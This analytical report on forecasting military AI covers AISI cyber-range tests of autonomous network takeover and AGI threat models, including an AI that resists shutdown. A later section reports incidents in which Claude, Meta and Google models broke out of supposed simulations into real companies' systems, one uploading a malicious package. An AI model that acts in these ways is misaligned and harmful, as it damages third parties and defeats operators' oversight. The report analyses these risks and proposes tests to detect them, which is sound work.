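A forecast date for AGI is an estimate of when it will exist, not when militaries will use it. Asked about military use, survey respondents blamed delays mostly on people and institutions, citing too few staff who understand AI, data scattered across incompatible systems, and slow purchasing. One wrote that "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure". Someone can therefore consistently expect AGI-like systems by 2032 and expect the US Army to still be debating how to buy one in 2035.

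Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. A government that plans to prepare only after a clear sign is therefore relying on a warning that many of its own specialists doubt will come.

### Multiplying the steps

To forecast whether a system will go from existing to being used regularly, an analyst can break the forecast into steps and estimate the chance of each one, assuming the earlier ones have happened. For example, an analyst might ask whether, by 2036, US units will regularly use pilotless drone swarms that divide targets among themselves despite jamming.

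| Step | Without a major war | With a major war |
|---|---|---|
| A working prototype exists | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Engineers make a version that is rugged and that factories can produce in quantity | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Officials test and approve it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Units adopt it as part of their normal work | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| All four steps | 8% | 46% |

Without a war, the chance of regular use is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. A newspaper could accurately report that experts think such swarms are 80 per cent likely to exist by 2036, but a reader who took that as the chance of regular use would overestimate it tenfold.

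The last three steps gather up the eight barriers to fielding, many of which a major war would lower. In the example, war raises those steps to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The chance that a prototype exists stays at 0.8, because money and urgency may not solve the hardest technical problems. If a major war is 10 per cent likely before 2036, the overall forecast is:

(0.9 × 8%) + (0.1 × 46%) = about 12%

The war is unlikely, but it accounts for more than a third of the combined 12 per cent forecast. A commander should see the separate forecasts, 8 per cent without the war and 46 per cent with it, as well as the combined one, because the swarms would matter most in a war. If a crisis raised the chance of war from 10 to 30 per cent, the combined forecast would rise to about 19 per cent without any change in the technology. The war would have to start early enough, since one that broke out in 2035 would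 leave little time to build and approve anything.

An analyst can use the chain to decide what to investigate. Proving that a prototype will exist would raise the peacetime forecast only from 8 to 10 per cent. Finding that units are keener than expected, so that the probability of adoption rises from 0.4 to 0.6, would raise it to 12 per cent. Interviews with drone operators might therefore be more useful than another review of swarm algorithms.

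Small errors compound when the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. If each of the last three estimates could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent, so reporting 8 per cent without a range would suggest too much precision. Adding steps can also make a forecast too low if the analyst treats related steps as independent. Six steps that are each 80 per cent likely give 26 per cent, and twelve give 7 per cent, though the analyst may have added the extra six only to be thorough. Units that have watched a swarm pass a demanding test are much more likely to adopt it, so the estimate for adoption should assume that the swarm passed.

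Analysts can check a forecast against what happened to similar programmes. If one in five comparable weapons reached regular use within ten years of a prototype, an analyst who estimates 8 per cent needs to give a specific reason for the lower figure, such as the difficulty of communicating under jamming. Analysts also need to explain their choice of comparison, because programmes such as Replicator and LUCAS had very different results.

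### Cyber attack moved faster

Software can pass through these steps much faster than a drone or a ship, and autonomous cyber attack is the clearest recent case. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first time a model completed one, in April 2026. The range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

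| Report | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower (includes industrial equipment) | A newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
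| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's estimates of growth in autonomous AI cyber capability have repeatedly been too slow. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes timing tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimating the longest tasks a model can finish 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The difference matters to planners because the tasks would become about three times longer in a year at the first rate and about six times longer at the second.

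The test was also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. AISI could tell that the model was better than its predecessors but not by how much, and it warned that so few long tasks made the estimates uncertain.

The institute then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in a median of 42.6 hours for $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 15.4 hours for $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

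The result has limits, in part because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent. In a separate evaluation on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 per cent of hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. A defended military network could still stop these models, but it may not stop the next ones, given that eight months earlier the best model usually failed on a weakly defended network.

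### From test results to attacks

Attackers were making heavy use of AI within a few months, and officials noticed a little later. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) described the same gap between fixes and attacks in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

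Three weeks later, on 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had begun weeks before officials described it in public, so an analyst who treated the lack of a visible rise in October as evidence of safety would have been misled. The reports do not measure quite the same thing, however, because the earlier ones covered attacks in general and the later one covered AI-assisted attacks.

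The autumn attacks do not prove that criminals have the abilities AISI measured in December. According to the NCSC, the attackers combined hacking frameworks, originally designed for testing an organisation's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them speed, scale and persistence but no new kind of attack. The capability that spread in the autumn was older and cheaper than that of the most capable models, which were still doing things in tests that ordinary attackers had not been seen to do.

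Attackers could move quickly because they skip some of the steps that slow an armed force. A criminal gang needs no factory, no procurement office and no lawyer's approval. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has argued that defenders cannot yet put AI to work as freely as attackers can. With invented numbers again, the contrast might look like this for regular use by the end of 2027:

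| Step | Criminal gang | Military cyber unit |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model exists | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Someone turns it into a reliable tool | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Officials approve it | Not needed | 0.6 |
| The group adopts it | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| All steps | 72% | 38% |

Both figures are far above the 8 per cent for the drone swarm, because the first two steps are nearly complete. The military unit may lag behind the gang even if it has better engineers. But a government in a crisis could approve such a tool in days, so the military figure could rise suddenly.

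### Faster progress in AI itself

Evidence from software engineering suggests that rapid progress is not confined to hacking, where it might depend on how easily a model can check whether an attack worked. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has tracked the length of software tasks that models can complete. AISI calculated from METR's results that this length had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is about sevenfold growth per year. That is close to the pace AISI found for cyber tasks in February.

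These results are only indirect evidence about military systems. As AISI points out, its tasks cover only some of the skills that matter in a real cyberattack, and they resemble a battle even less.

For a physical system, faster AI progress mainly affects the first step of the chain. In the swarm example, making a prototype certain raises the peacetime forecast from 8 to 10 per cent. If AI also helped engineers design parts and find faults, raising the engineering step from 0.5 to 0.7, the forecast would reach 14 per cent. AI does much less to persuade commanders to trust a machine or committees to retire old aircraft, so those steps would limit how soon the system is fielded. Software that a small team can put into use by itself has few later steps to slow it down, so forecasts for it may need revising every few months.

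The pace also makes the older accuracy studies a less reliable guide. Kott and Perconti found that information technology is easier to predict. That may still hold for predicting what will exist by a distant date, but AISI's repeated underestimates in 2025 and 2026 suggest that it does not hold for timing.

### Writing a forecast that others can check

An analyst can make a forecast easier to test by naming the system, the user, the conditions and the date. In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* carried a warning that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The warning has a date and a target, but "AI-powered" could include a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a deceptive email to a water company. People who disagree about the danger could still agree on whether a stricter version had come true: "By the end of November 2028, an AI system will choose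 and carry out most of the steps of an attack that interrupts water or electricity for at least 1,000 people in Britain."

For each step in the chain, the analyst can also name a warning indicator, an observable event that should change the forecast or trigger a planned response. For the drone swarm, a successful independent test under jamming would raise the engineering estimate, and a new training course for swarm operators would raise the adoption estimate. The analyst should write down in advance how much each event would change the forecast. Otherwise it's easy to explain away an inconvenient event or overreact to a dramatic one.

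How often a forecast is revised should depend on how quickly the technology changes. A yearly review is probably enough for a submarine-tracking network, which would take years to build at sea. AISI's cyber estimates became outdated within about three months, so a yearly review would have missed most of what happened in 2026. Each revision should keep the old numbers alongside the new ones, so that after several years the analyst can check whether events rated 10 per cent likely happened about one time in ten, and correct for any habit of expecting prototypes to reach units too soon or software to improve too slowly.

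## Assessing what advanced systems would do if they were fielded

A forecast gives the chance that an armed force will have a system by a certain date. Analysts can use conditional analysis to answer the separate question of what the system would then do. They assume that the capability works, then ask how physics, production and the enemy's response would still limit it.

Even if software could recognise every missile launcher in every satellite photograph, the cameras still couldn't see through cloud. Satellites might pass over a given road only once an hour, and constant coverage would need many more of them. The enemy could also park its launchers in tunnels. The software would therefore help a great deal on a clear day against a careless enemy, but much less at other times.

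Analysts should assume as little as possible about what a system can do. An analyst who assumes that AI can find mobile missiles, rather than only that software can read reconnaissance photographs, has assumed the answer. Analysts should also keep findings about a system's effects separate from forecasts of whether it will be built, because a finding that a system would be disastrous is not evidence that anyone will build it.

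### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) is a broad example of the method. Seven RAND researchers assumed that human brainpower would no longer be a bottleneck in war and asked how this would affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against dispersed command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

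For the first contest they used a model of attrition that Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. Suppose side A has A aircraft, each with lethality a, and side B has B aircraft, each with lethality b. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, each side's losses depend on the number and lethality of its opponents:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle, so the side with the larger product of lethality and squared numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force has more shooters and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. As the US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains, doubling a force's size quadruples its power under this law.

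ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes how the RAND team applied the law to 1945. Germany's Me 262 jet had a lethality advantage of roughly 9 to 1 over the American P-51D Mustang. Since the square root of 9 is 3, the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to offset that advantage. The team thinks 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage either side could get over a sophisticated opponent.

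The same arithmetic applies to 300 excellent autonomous fighters against 950 cheap ones. The excellent fleet's strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap fleet's is 950², or 902,500. The cheap fleet destroys all 300 excellent fighters and has about 304 aircraft left (the square root of the difference), so it loses about 646.

The robotic fleet could also be less expensive. The team estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 cheap aircraft cost as much as 202 expensive ones, and the expensive aircraft would need a lethality advantage of more than 22 to 1 (4.7²) to win. Robotic aircraft save money because they need no cockpit or pilot training, and an air force can store them for years like missiles.

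However, the result depends on how many drones are produced. The cheap fleet needs more than 900 aircraft to win, so it would lose if just over 5 per cent of its 950 failed to arrive. The Replicator programme's shortfall was far larger. The enemy could also bomb the drones in storage or buy cheap drones of its own. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that drones had given neither side in Ukraine a decisive advantage, partly because each quickly copied the other.

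The square law also assumes that the cheap aircraft can all fire at once. If they had to fight one at a time, a fleet's strength would depend on its lethality multiplied by its number of aircraft, rather than by the square of that number. The excellent fleet would then win by 2,700 to 950 and lose about 106 aircraft. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the cheap drones have the range and radio links to attack together before accepting that the larger fleet will win.

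The RAND team expects armed forces to build "fog of war machines", software that manages deception. Such a program could direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move real units when no satellite is overhead. The team disagrees with a popular prediction, made by Christian Brose of the arms maker Anduril and quoted in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), that in a world full of sensors hiding "will be far more difficult, if not impossible."

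The team's reasoning is partly mathematical. Working out which signals come from which vehicles is "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. A 2019 essay in War on the Rocks had already argued that deception could exploit this. But NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and delivery firms plan good routes every day although finding the perfect route is also NP-hard. The team's stronger point is that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have, so it could not tell a decoy from a real launcher if the two looked identical to every sensor.

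The RAND team expects commanders to continue to set objectives and let local units decide how to meet them, because forward units would still know things that headquarters doesn't, and the reverse. It doesn't expect AI to lead to a single machine general or to swarms that decide everything for themselves. This conclusion depends on poor communications. Where links are fast and hard to jam, headquarters could see most of what its units see, and the case for central control would be stronger.

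In cyberspace, the RAND team sees a possible long-term advantage for defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw among millions of lines of code, but AI could help programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. The defender's own AI would then become a target, since an attacker who took over a security program could gain access to the whole network. In the autumn of 2026, AI-assisted attacks rose even as software makers issued fixes at record rates. This doesn't refute the team's argument, which concerns code that AI has written well from the start. But armed forces will rely on older code for many years, so attackers could keep their advantage for a long time.

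### Five problems that AGI might create

Analysts can use the same method to test broader claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described five dangers of AGI to a US Senate subcommittee, drawing on a paper written with RAND colleague Joel Predd. Practitioners disagree about when AGI might arrive, but an analyst can examine each danger without settling the date.

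The first is a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a sudden and decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyber attack so effective that the victim cannot strike back in cyberspace. An attacker would struggle to know in advance that it would work, because a rehearsal on the real network might look like the start of a war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also doubts that the first country to build advanced AI would gain the benefits at once, and expects them to build up over time and be partly offset by accidents.

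The second danger Mitre describes is a gradual shift in the balance of power towards states that adopt AGI widely. This shift would happen through contests like the four that the RAND team studied, which include quantity versus quality and hiding versus finding. The main reason to doubt it is that rivals adapt, as Russia and Ukraine did with drones, so their gains may cancel out. Mitre's argument is strongest where one state adapts much more slowly than another.

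AGI might also act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches people without expertise to make dangerous weapons. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building it. Someone trying to make a poison still needs materials and laboratory skill, although AI agents may help with some of the work. This difference matters little for malicious software, because an AI system that can write and test the code can do most of the building.

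The fourth danger is that AGI becomes an independent actor, pursues aims its designers never intended and resists being turned off. A sceptic can reply that damage by an AI system does not show that it has lasting aims of its own. Jackson describes a more ordinary possibility, "normal AI accidents", which could be serious without any machine seeking power. The term adapts the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine.

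Finally, the race to build AGI could itself cause a war. Governments might act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve, even if they are wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) points out that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume states will behave carelessly. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want equipment that works. But a cautious government may still build more weapons when it feels threatened, and its rival may see those weapons as a threat.

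### Whether AI could expose missile submarines

Several of these dangers arise in the question of whether AI could expose second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons a state expects to have left to retaliate with after an attack. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat such forces. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

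The first way requires finding every submarine. Even if AI could extract every useful signal from every sensor, it would still have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter while commercial shipping makes the oceans noisier. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because their crews cannot detect each other.

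AI could help find submarines by combining weak clues from several sources. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the strongest case that this could succeed. Pimpale argues that a large constellation of radar satellites could look for wakes continuously, and that satellites with lasers could find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites had found.

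Physics limits each part of this plan. Radar can detect the wake only in certain conditions and only if the submarine is moving, while the lasers need clear weather. A submarine that stayed still under cloud would avoid both. The drones would have to fill the gaps, and in 2020 they were far from able to. Konaev and colleagues cited a 2019 RAND survey of 178 types of underwater drone and 89 types of unmanned surface vessel, and noted that most were small or medium-sized, with low speed and endurance. Most of those meant for security or anti-submarine work could only detect and identify a target. Six years later, Winter-Levy still described most underwater drones as having fairly low endurance and a limited range for covert communication.

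If a drone could detect a quiet submarine from 5 miles away, it would cover about 79 square miles. Watching 10 million square miles would take about 127,000 drones, or twice as many if each spent half its time travelling or recharging. The 5-mile range is invented for this rough calculation, but even at 10 miles, more than 30,000 drones would need to be on station.

An attacker would need far fewer drones to follow submarines from port or wait for them in narrow passages. The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through places such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Horowitz thinks AI-linked sensors in such places could make tracking easier again. The method would work less well against American submarines, which reach the open ocean directly. Russia and China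 can also keep their submarines close to home and protect them with their own sensors.

Pimpale replies that cost has always been the main obstacle, and that AI could cut it tenfold by the mid-2030s. The evidence comes from two American launch companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some savings there too, since a satellite part that sells for $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. This shows that large savings are possible for some parts, but it does not establish a tenfold saving for a whole fleet.

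Even good tracking may not be enough, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, at least one would survive 40 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, at least one would still survive about 10 per cent of the time. The chances might be linked in practice, since a method that exposed one submarine could expose others of the same design. The attacker would have no safe way to test this, because it could not rehearse destroying a rival's whole fleet.

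### Mobile missiles and the other routes

AI is more likely to expose mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry nuclear missiles in Russia and China, than submarines. Satellites can see roads far better than into the sea, and public parades provide photographs for training the software. The main benefit would be speed. A launcher that drives at 40 miles an hour for 30 minutes after its last sighting could be anywhere within 20 miles, an area of about 1,260 square miles. If AI cut the delay to three minutes, the area would shrink to about 13 square miles, which an attacker could cover with far fewer warheads.

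The defender has inexpensive countermeasures. Doubling a launcher's speed makes the search area four times larger. Crews can put netting over roads and move at night, and adding 400 convincing decoys to 100 launchers would create 500 possible targets. Lalwani credits some of these ideas to the researcher Thomas MacDonald, and adds that in a crisis a state could also attack the satellites, a much more provocative step. A first strike would have to overcome these measures and hit the submarines at the same moment. Even if the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines and 100 launchers, at least one would survive two times out of three.

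Missile defence could stop some of the survivors, but it has less than 30 minutes to track and hit warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, often among decoys. Winter-Levy says a system the United States is considering might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's. Pimpale gives the example of a $10 million interceptor that stops a $1 million missile. The interceptor's price would have to fall tenfold just to match the missile's. In Pimpale's version of a winning defence, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold fall.

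Cyber attacks on command networks are harder to judge, because states keep the networks' weaknesses and defences secret. An attack might delay retaliation long enough to help the rest of a strike, but it might also fail to prevent retaliation. For example, British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports much of the CSET team's doubt in 2020. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, similarly argues that even a very large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. These arguments rely on public information, and a navy that had learned to track submarines would hide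 it. The case that AI could expose submarines would be strongest if one country's AI improved so fast that its rivals had no time to respond.

### Why fear of exposure matters sooner

A government can act on the fear of losing its submarines before it loses any. Konaev and colleagues note that Russia and China have long worried about a surprise attack on their nuclear forces. If either came to believe that AI had exposed those forces, it might use them early in a crisis. Pimpale expects governments to start reacting before anyone finishes building the satellites and interceptors, by adding more warheads, threatening satellites or targeting a rival's AI industry.

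States might also adopt launch on warning, which means firing back before the first enemy warhead has landed. This protects missiles from a first strike but leaves little time to discover a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Suppose a state has one serious false alarm every 20 years and a new launch policy gives each alarm a 2 per cent chance of ending in a launch. The policy would add a risk of about 3 per cent of a mistaken launch over 30 years, even if no rival ever built a tracking network.

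Conventional weapons can also cause this fear. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors, AI and accurate conventional missiles could together threaten mobile nuclear forces without first use of nuclear weapons. A state losing launchers in a conventional war could not be sure whether its enemy was trying to disarm it.

Horowitz argues that the more confident a government is in its second-strike forces, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. A state that relies on a few launchers may therefore be less willing to wait than one with many quiet submarines. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test this yet. A network that tracks every submarine remains an advanced-system risk, but fear of one could change nuclear policy now.

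### The test break-ins of 2026

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside the limits their operators set, in ways the operators cannot promptly stop. The most relevant recent evidence comes from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real external systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of code that programmers download and reuse.

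Other companies had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported one at Meta, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that a Google model had entered the systems of three companies. So the problem was not limited to one company's training or test equipment.

People made the first mistake by leaving a connection open, and the models were doing the kind of task that testers had given them. Anthropic still judged that the models had misbehaved, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, which do not include a separate incident that British government testers reported.

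The incidents show that a capable model can carry an assigned attack past its intended boundary, and that telling the model about the boundary is a poor substitute for a physical barrier. They are much weaker evidence that models seek power or resist being turned off. They also don't show how often models cross such boundaries. To estimate that rate, an analyst would need the number of runs in which a model had the chance to do so, since four break-ins in 1,000 test runs would be far more worrying than four in a million.

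They also do not show how a military system would behave. An armed force might use a different model, restrict its access and keep an operator watching. It might also remove safeguards and deliberately connect the model to an enemy's network, which would allow a model that acts recklessly to do more harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) compares a highly capable AI system with an insider threat, since a trusted employee with passwords can do more damage than a stranger. Giving such a system more access makes it more useful but also makes its failures more serious.

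The same failure could happen in a military exercise. Suppose a cyber unit rehearses an attack on a copy of a foreign power grid, and someone accidentally connects the copy to the real one. A model that dismissed signs that the grid was real could cut off electricity to a city, and the foreign government would probably see a deliberate attack. Defence ministries can test for this safely by building a closed network, marking part of it as off limits, planting evidence that this part is real, and counting how often the model enters it. They should also order the model to stop halfway through and record how long it takes to comply.

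### Writing warning indicators

Conditional analysis identifies the limits that keep a danger in check, and a good warning indicator shows that one of those limits is failing. "Progress in underwater drones" is too vague an indicator, because some progress happens every year. A better one would be an underwater drone following a submarine for 30 days while the submarine's crew tries to escape, which would show that endurance, speed and sensing had all improved enough to matter.

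The indicators below are examples, and their thresholds are starting points for discussion.

| Case | Warning indicator | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Massed drones | A factory delivers 1,000 combat aircraft of one type in a year, and hundreds attack together in an exercise | Production and coordination no longer prevent a large, cheap force |
| Hiding and finding | In an exercise, searchers find 90 per cent of launchers despite decoys and netting | Cheap countermeasures are failing |
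| Command | A headquarters keeps control of its units through a week of heavy jamming | Central control is becoming practical |
| Cyber wonder weapon | A model repeatedly takes over unfamiliar networks while skilled defenders try to stop it | Active defence no longer holds |
| Help for non-experts | In a controlled trial, AI helps beginners finish a difficult laboratory task that others cannot | Practical skill is becoming a weaker barrier |
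| Exposed submarines | A drone follows an evading submarine for 30 days | Submarines are harder to hide |
| Fear of exposure | A nuclear state adopts launch on warning and cites AI tracking as a reason | The danger has begun, whatever the technology can do |
| Loss of control | Outside a test, a model keeps working after its operators order it to stop | Operators can no longer rely on a basic safeguard |

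An indicator is more useful if it would rarely appear for an innocent reason. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is building a network to track submarines. The rival then launches a large group of radar satellites. That might be 90 per cent likely if it is building the network and 30 per cent likely if it isn't, since such satellites have many other uses. The launch should raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent. Drones that follow submarines out of port might be 60 per cent likely if the rival is building the network and 2 per cent likely if it isn't, so seeing them instead should raise the estimate from 5 per cent to about 61 per cent.

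The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask what evidence would change their minds and whether it will arrive in time. A warning three years before a threat comes too late if the response takes ten, as a new class of submarine might. The analyst then needs an earlier sign, such as a budget for submarine-hunting drones or a first trial against a submarine that isn't trying to escape.

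Analysts have to look for indirect signs of secret programmes. A navy that had learned to follow submarines would not announce it, but its rival might suddenly change patrol routes or keep more submarines in port. Such behaviour could have several explanations, so the analyst should write them down before seeing it. The analyst should also list results that would reduce concern. For example, if drones keep losing a submarine whose crew is deliberately making noise, they are unlikely to follow one whose crew is trying to hide.

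## Which policies each kind of risk calls for

Governments can base policies for near-term systems on test results and accident records. Most of these policies change how an armed force buys, tests or uses equipment. Policies for advanced systems have to start before anyone can measure the harm, so the losses they would cause if the danger never came matter more. Many American deadlines for both kinds of policy fell in 2026, and the Pentagon appears to have missed several.

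### Independent testing

Independent tests reduce near-term risk by finding faults before they cause harm. Testers may need only weeks to run a language model on stored intelligence files, but years to test a new aircraft. Testing a system that turns out to be sound uses some money and delays its use, but a fault in an untested system may go unnoticed until it causes a mistaken strike.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's main independent tester, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Kane and Chaudhry put the loss at about half, while Steckler put it at nearly 74 per cent, perhaps because the two counts cover different groups of workers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems,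 watchdog warns* (2026), the testing office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, and troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. It had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that oversight. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

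Congress has also ordered a check designed for AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the Pentagon to form a team by 1 June 2026 to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method is due a year later, and the Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A company that releases a model every three months could release eight between the law's enactment and the 2028 deadline. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the Pentagon had not set up the team.

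Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out a gap in the law's coverage. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year, and systems still in research don't count. A powerful model that only 40 planners use to choose targets could therefore be exempt from the required assessment.

Existing rules also need people to enforce them. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October GAO report in which officials said that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that the audit found the AI oversight office 70 per cent understaffed. That figure needs checking against the audit, but Kane and Chaudhry also describe an oversight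 office that lost staff soon after it began to write clearer testing procedures.

### Operator training

Training can help operators catch a larger share of a system's errors. A course takes days or weeks, so little is lost if the risk turns out to be small. But a poor course can do harm, because a little knowledge of AI may make operators trust it too much.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered a training curriculum within 120 days on what current AI can and cannot do. Congress had already ordered a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Basumallik and colleagues praise Congress for including beginners as well as experts. The task force was due by April 2026, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had not established the sandbox by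 August.

Operators can also lose skills. Analysts who can no longer read a satellite photograph without software, for example, cannot check the software's reading of it. The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence act would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects essential military skills.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, lowers risk by making senior officials answer for a weapon before troops use it. As Basumallik and colleagues explain, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason and expected duration,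 but the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice if it extends the waiver.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though the Congressional Research Service notes that many news reports say it does. Officials have also misdescribed it. In June 2026, one told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive has no such requirement, so an analyst should rely on its text.

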